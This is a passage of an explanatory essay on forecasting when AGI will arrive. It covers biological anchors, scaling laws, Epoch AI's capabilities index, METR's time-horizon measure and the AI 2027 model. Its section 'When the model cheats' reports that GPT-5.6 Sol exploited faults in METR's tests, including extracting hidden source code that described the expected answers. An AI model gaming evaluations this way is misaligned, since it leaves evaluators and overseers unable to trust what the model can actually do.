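Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The most recent one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

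She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. Many researchers can work directly on image classification, a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

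Halving every 16 months is 1.7-fold progress a year. Without the adjustment, Cotra's trends would have given growth of about 3.2x a year and a date near 2044, so the adjustment made the date about six years later. Most of the error came from treating progress on AlexNet's task as typical.

Alexander explains that later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the compute needed for it, while far more remained to be found for frontier tasks.

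In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, compared old and new chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. By that measure, software mattered much less than hardware, but it mattered far more for reaching the level of chess programs in 2015, because nobody could scale the old programs up to that level. The second comparison is the relevant one for forecasting AGI, because no existing system has reached that level.

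Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", though Cotra could hardly have found a much better estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020, when she knew of only one other systematic study. She could have given the input a range, as Hobbhahn suggested. A range of 1.3x to 3x a year moves the date in the table from about 2051 to about 2036. Her published distribution instead gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

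The measured rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate of 3x combines different tests and can't fully separate better algorithms from better data. Some improvements also don't carry over from one generation of models to the next.

### Where 2030 comes from

Alexander reports that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers, gives AGI in 2030. He treats this as evidence that the method was sound and only an input was wrong. But Crox had changed the threshold as well as the growth rates.

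Davidson's original threshold was $10^{36}$ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024, which he put at about $10^{27}$ FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Working forward from 2.5 per cent, Crox arrived at a new threshold of $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below the old one.

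| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate of about 2030 also allows for slower growth in compute and for scenarios from 2026 to 2035. About half the shift from 2040 therefore comes from measured trends. The rest depends on his 2.5 per cent figure and on Davidson's curve from partial to full automation. Crox said the figure was hard to base on data, and nobody has been able to check the curve beyond its first few per cent.

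The growth rate could also fall before effective compute reaches either threshold. Crox expected companies to be able to afford the pace of growth in training compute only until around 2030, when a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next model. The 12-year wait at 10.7x ends in 2032, so a slowdown around 2030 would push that date back.

### Untested thresholds

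If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, it is about $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2026, well past the lifetime anchor's median of $10^{28}$. Nobody has confirmed that any existing system is AGI, which is evidence against the anchor, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5 per cent. Present systems have not reached the median of any other anchor, or even the $10^{30}$ FLOP that her formula gives for a horizon of one second.

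Alexander thinks the horizon anchors have been partly tested. He rules out horizons of seconds because METR finds that AI systems can complete tasks that take people hours, and he doubts that AGI needs horizons of years because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. However, the length of task a model can complete is not the same thing as Cotra's horizon length, which is about feedback during training. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word, an extremely short horizon. If they can do tasks that take people hours, that would if anything support the short-horizon anchor.

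He also says the choice of anchor matters less than people thought, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. He can't tell whether averaging the anchors worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. It is too early to credit either explanation, because nobody has compared the average with a real threshold. The choice also mattered more at the growth rate Cotra assumed, 2.5x a year, where moving the threshold by a factor of a thousand changes the date by about seven and a half years. At 10.7x a year, it changes the date by only three.

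The remaining support for the corrected model is its agreement with informed opinion, which Alexander says also centres on dates around 2030. The original model had the same kind of support. When Alexander reviewed it in 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2052, exactly Cotra's date. He wondered whether so many methods were converging on the truth or whether forecasters were adjusting their numbers to fit one another. Both the model's date and informed opinion have since moved about twenty years earlier.

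## Predicting abilities from scaling laws

Cotra took most of her thresholds from biology, but forecasters can also extrapolate from AI models themselves, using a *scaling law*. This is a formula for how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more compute to train it, and it has predicted those errors well over several orders of magnitude of compute. To forecast AGI, forecasters also have to know which abilities come with a given level of error, and they have had much less success with that.

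### How errors fall with compute

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of ln 7, or 1.95. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, here 7, which is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss.

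In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with some trends holding over seven orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Hoffmann's team estimated $A$ = 406, $B$ = 411, $\alpha$ = 0.34, $\beta$ = 0.28 and $E$ = 1.69. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because most sentences could continue in more than one way. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4.

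Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations. If developers split their compute $C$ between parameters and data in the best proportion, the formula simplifies to

$$L(C) = E + c\,C^{-0.154}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes about 90 times the compute.

Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and concluded that both should be about 3.2 times larger. They then built Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on most tests. Kaplan's curves had fitted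 his data very well, but his advice still led developers towards models that were too large.

The most impressive forecast from a scaling law is OpenAI's for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company fitted a curve with a term for irreducible loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest. It published these predictions only after it had the results, so outsiders have to take its word that it made them beforehand.

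### Ten correct steps

A smooth fall in loss can produce an abrupt gain in ability. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task in $0.8^{10}$, or 11 per cent, of attempts. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95 per cent, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
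|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 ten-step problems, a model with 50 per cent accuracy on each step would usually score zero. A forecaster who saw only the scores of such models might conclude that they were making no progress.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities *emergent* and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply in larger versions.

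In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps in ability as language models grow come mostly from how the tests are scored. In one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps appeared under one of two scores that give no partial credit. When the team scored arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the same models improved smoothly with size.

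This makes forecasting easier in principle, because accuracy per step can be measured in small models. But users usually need the whole answer to be right, and to predict how often it will be, a forecaster must also know how many steps the task has and whether the model can correct its own mistakes. A model that is 80 per cent accurate per step and then corrects half of its errors reaches 90 per cent, which more than triples its chance of getting ten steps right. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly whichever score researchers use.

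In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often test scores follow a predictable curve. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39 per cent) had scores that closely fit a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

The results also depended on how researchers ran the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and say better methods may make scores more predictable. Their result is a reason to distrust untested extrapolations of a single task, but it doesn't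 show that forecasting is impossible.

Performance averaged over many tasks improves more smoothly than performance on a single task, because jumps on different tasks come at different times. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* uses this to argue that general measures of performance should be fairly predictable, at least over short periods.

### The Direct Approach

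Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used loss to predict transformative AI without predicting any test scores. In their method, the Direct Approach, a hypothetical judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. They reason that if an expert judge can't tell even after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, the model must be about as good at writing papers as scientists are.

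The excess loss, $L - E$, is the evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, on average. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90 per cent sure must collect ln 9, or 2.2 units of evidence, in one direction. Because one verdict in ten is wrong, the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76. People notice less than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, $s$:

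$$\text{tokens needed} \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens to identify its writing. A person with a slowdown of 50 would need about 350 tokens (roughly 260 words).

The table uses this formula and Hoffmann's constants to estimate how much training compute it would take to fool a judge for a given length of text.

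| Length of text | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Slowdown of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, a short blog post | $10^{31}$ FLOP | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| 5,600 tokens, a scientific paper | $10^{36}$ | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| 100,000 tokens, a book | $10^{44}$ | $4 \times 10^{39}$ | $10^{35}$ |

Text ten times as long takes about three million times the compute, because excess loss falls slowly as compute grows. Small changes in the assumptions about the judge or the text length therefore change the compute estimate enormously. Staff at Epoch AI guessed both inputs in an internal poll. Their median guess for the slowdown was 53, with a range of roughly 10 to 290, and their guesses for the required text length ranged from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

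Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A Go program, for example, may beat every human player while making moves no human would make. Developers may also find a method that needs less compute than imitation. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and adjusts for this by moving every estimate two sevenths of the way towards $10^{25}$ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so that $10^{32}$ becomes $10^{30}$. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method for Epoch AI, described it as a conditional forecast of an upper bound because it assumes that scaling laws continue to hold.

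The bound also fails if learning to imitate text doesn't make a model competent. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. If one token in a thousand contains the crucial idea in a proof, a model could have a very low loss and still be unable to find such ideas. Hoffmann's formula was also fitted to general text, mostly from the internet, rather than to scientific text.

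Epoch AI combined these thresholds with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. The interactive version, released in May 2023, gave a median date of 2036. Over the following months Epoch AI revised several inputs, including the annual growth in training spending, which it raised from 34–91 per cent to 146–246 per cent. The median moved to 2029, with a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. Epoch AI stressed that these were the outputs of a model and not its overall view.

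The scaling law was another source of error. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data and got different constants. With a slowdown of 50, the new constants lower the threshold for a scientific paper from $3 \times 10^{31}$ to about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP.

Researchers can test parts of the method now, which is an advantage over biological anchors. To measure the slowdown, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated verdicts. They also suggested checking whether the method gives the right amount of compute for games that computers have already mastered. They had done neither when they published.

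### An index of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the conversion from loss by extrapolating test results themselves. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale and fits a logistic curve to each:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's index value, $b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of its curve. The index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' results link their tests. Its units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

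According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Extending the old trend from GPT-4 Turbo's 128 in April 2024 gives about 145 by June 2026. The actual record was 162, which the old trend would not have reached until 2028.

The most likely cause of the break is the *reasoning model*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Earlier scores gave no sign of a change in training method, so a forecaster could have allowed for a break but could not have predicted its date or size from the curve. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would also have missed it, because the large gains of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual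 report can track*.

Part of the acceleration may come from where the old trend started. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals in March 2023 and stayed in first place for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, which makes that year's progress look slow. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but warns that the values before 2023 are very uncertain.

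Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It compared how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, predicted past results on four measures. On three measures, including the index, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

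The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved more slowly, which matters a great deal for a forecast of *general* intelligence.

Progress has been steady since the break. In Epoch AI's figures, the record score rose 13 points in the 11 months before GPT-5 and 12 in the 10 months after it. The line fitted to models up to June 2026 rises 14 points a year. It gave 165 for early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. An undated dashboard by Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows a record of 174. The line doesn't reach 174 until about April 2027, although that value was just inside the 90 per cent prediction range in mid-November 2026. The line has predicted scores well over short periods, but no value of the index stands for AGI,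 so extrapolating the line can't give a date for AGI.

### When tests run out

Steady progress on the index can look very rapid on a single benchmark. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest problems in that mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026 (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the test, replacing the original 50 problems with a set of 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

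The correction explains little of the rise. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on those problems, GPT-5.5 about 75 and Claude Fable 5 88. On the index, GPT-5.5 is only nine points above Opus 4.5, which is less than eight months of progress at the recent rate. A logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so a model needs only a modest gain in ability there to solve most of the test. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the low early scores would have predicted the end of the benchmark years too late.

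Other benchmarks have saturated nearly as fast. Sarma and colleagues write that models often reach near-maximum scores on leading tests within two years. Models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year.

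That last figure is suspicious. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent of those 138 had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score around 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

Saturation also makes the index less precise, because fewer tests can separate the best models. Epoch AI's 90 per cent margin is about 3 points wide for o1, from December 2024, and more than 6 for Claude Fable 5. New, harder tests can narrow the margin again.

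### Power, chips, data and money

Extending the compute trend also assumes that developers can keep building larger systems. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |
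| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays within and between chips | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

They concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. A later study by Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, also found that the obstacles to scaling through 2030 could probably be overcome.

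Power is the tightest of the four constraints. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts. The largest data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Developers would have to expand capacity at one site about sixfold in four years or spread the run over several sites.

Chip supply also limits the trend. Longterm Wiki, summarising Epoch AI's data, reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It reports that training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, mainly because of larger clusters of chips, longer training runs and better hardware. Training runs can't keep getting longer or taking a larger share of the world's chips, so growth in training compute should eventually slow towards the growth rate of the total supply.

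Data could run short sooner than the table suggests. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate data, but Hoffmann's formula wasn't fitted to any of these.

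The cost figures fit Crox's estimate that companies can afford this growth only until around 2030. According to Longterm Wiki, training costs are growing two to three times a year, and the largest run should cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs grow 2.5 times a year, the largest run would cost $16 billion in 2030 and $1.5 trillion in 2035, over 1 per cent of the world's output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, so the 2030 figure is affordable if investors stay willing. They may not, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, mentions a sharp market fall in November 2026.

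With Hoffmann's constants and the methods of 2022, even the feasible run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would fall short of the Direct Approach's threshold for a scientific paper, by a factor of about 150 at a slowdown of 50. If algorithms improve threefold a year, five years of progress would close that gap before 2030. With a more observant judge, at a slowdown of 10, the run would still be hundreds of times too small after eight years of progress. The forecast therefore depends more on how observant the judge is than on whether enough power stations are built for the run.

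Developers might also slow down deliberately. thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, measured after initial training, has fallen over time, and has proposed using this measure to pace AI development. Scaling laws predict perplexity better than any other quantity, but it wouldn't reflect gains from later reinforcement learning, which seems to account for much of the acceleration since 2024.

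## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure uses a familiar unit, hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure as the *50% time horizon*, the time skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper extrapolates the trend in this measure to estimate when AI could do a month's work, and several well-known AGI forecasts now start from its chart.

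### Timing people and testing models

METR's first set contained 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and 30 hours.

| Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Infer conversion rules from examples and write a program that applies them |
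| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR timed paid professionals with about five years' experience as they did the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. On the longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so a 50 per cent success rate is close to theirs.

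Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the length of the task, $h$ the model's horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they can complete. The 50 per cent success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

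### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

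The last two values come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised measure that METR (2026) released in January. Each has a wide margin of error, which for Opus 4.5 runs from just under 3 hours to 12 hours.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single value, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. But the trend depends on which models the forecaster includes. The January release gives three doubling times for three starting years. A working month is 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which leads to these dates:

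| Models included | Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

The longest window has the most data, but it includes models that developers trained in quite different ways. The shortest window contains few models, but it mainly covers the period of reasoning models, which is a reason from outside the data to prefer it. Kwa and colleagues faced the same choice in 2025. In their long trend, task length doubled every 207 days, which gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for one-month AI. They noticed growth might have sped up in 2024, and calculated that the faster trend would give a 50% chance of one-month AI by the end of 2027. They had little confidence in that result because it was based on only seven models.

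The faster trend has been more accurate so far. At a doubling every 207 days, the record would have risen from o3's two hours to 5.4 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. The measured value was more than twice that, which implies a doubling about every 115 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached more than half of that by February. A common estimate is now a doubling every four months, which puts the one-month horizon in about May 2027.

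Those dates are for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, and partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had proposed "one-month AGI" as a milestone. METR's extrapolation does not give a date for Ngo's milestone, which requires an AI to outperform most experts at any task they could do in a month.

### Too few long tasks

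METR can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only if it has tasks that the model often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated within weeks of its release. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

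The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the new version, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The models were the same, but the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Because older models now had shorter horizons and newer ones longer, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it delays an extrapolated date by only about six weeks at the current pace.

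Nguyen and Fithian have a more serious concern about longer tasks. In their reanalysis, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and they see no reason why it should rise steadily beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again, the horizon would grow rapidly with little gain in ability, whereas a steep rise in difficulty would make it stall. The plateau they found can't explain the horizon's recent pace of growth, though, because o3 and its successors already had horizons longer than 30 minutes.

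### Half the time and most of the time

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings. If doublings take four months, a model that completes tasks of a given length 80% of the time should come about nine months after one that completes them half the time.

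Horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure, because METR would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The logistic curve can be used to estimate them roughly. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, $\beta$ is about 0.86, which determines the horizons at other success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simpler possibility that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay.

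| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 56 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The two columns differ by a factor of three at a 99 per cent success rate, and METR's data aren't sufficient to tell which is more accurate. On either curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be dependable only on tasks of a few minutes. This matters less for a forecast of AGI than for an employer today, because the delay between reaching a given horizon at 50 per cent and at 99 per cent may be short. On the logistic curve it is 7.7 doublings, or about two and a half years if each doubling takes four months and the curve keeps its shape.

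### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated its cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% margin of error |
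|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the current rate. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks honestly, and excluding the attempts where it cheated removes several of the long tasks that matter most. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

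METR then rebuilt its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

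### Tidier than real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can usually check the answer. Most jobs are less clearly defined. A programmer at a company has to remember old decisions, deal with colleagues and work out what the customer wants. METR's tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on them than on other work.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR also gave models real programming jobs from its own work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the people who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR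 therefore advises comparing a model with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

If tidy tasks inflate the measured time horizon but not its growth rate, the effect on the forecast is modest. Dividing the horizon by 5 to 18 removes 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, a delay of 9 to 17 months at the current pace. A slower growth rate in real work would delay the forecast much more, and even METR's messiest tasks are tidy enough to score.

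The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth is slower outside the tests. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI in their own research. He finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. This is the most direct evidence against the extrapolation so far. However, four months is only one doubling on METR's trend, and staff may hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

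Some of METR's new results also support the objection. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. A model with a one-month horizon on programming tasks that can be checked could still be unable to choose a research project worth a month's work.

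### AI 2027 and doublings that speed up

The best-known forecast to use METR's data is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, and Scott Alexander, who reviewed the Biological Anchors report, co-wrote the scenario. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

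Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind it, which forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". One of its two methods extended METR's trend from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, with a doubling time of about four and a half months. The model allowed for ordinary exponential growth, but it gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_1$, then $n$ doublings take

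$$T_1 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

The total never exceeds $10\,T_1$, or 45 months, however large $n$ becomes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, a finite-time singularity like the one in the population equation.

An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. If a system could do any task people can do, however long, its success rate would not fall to 50 per cent at any length. Kwa and colleagues agree that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential curve never reaches. Supporters of the faster curve also suggest that later doublings should be easier, because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

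The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing in part that the accelerating curve barely depends on the measurement it starts from. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
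| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 234 months | 45 months |

The accelerating curve puts a system that can do nothing useful only eight months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The predicted date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent, and nobody had measured the 10 per cent. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the history of AI poorly, and that many curves that diverge widely in the future would fit the data equally well, since there were about a dozen models to fit.

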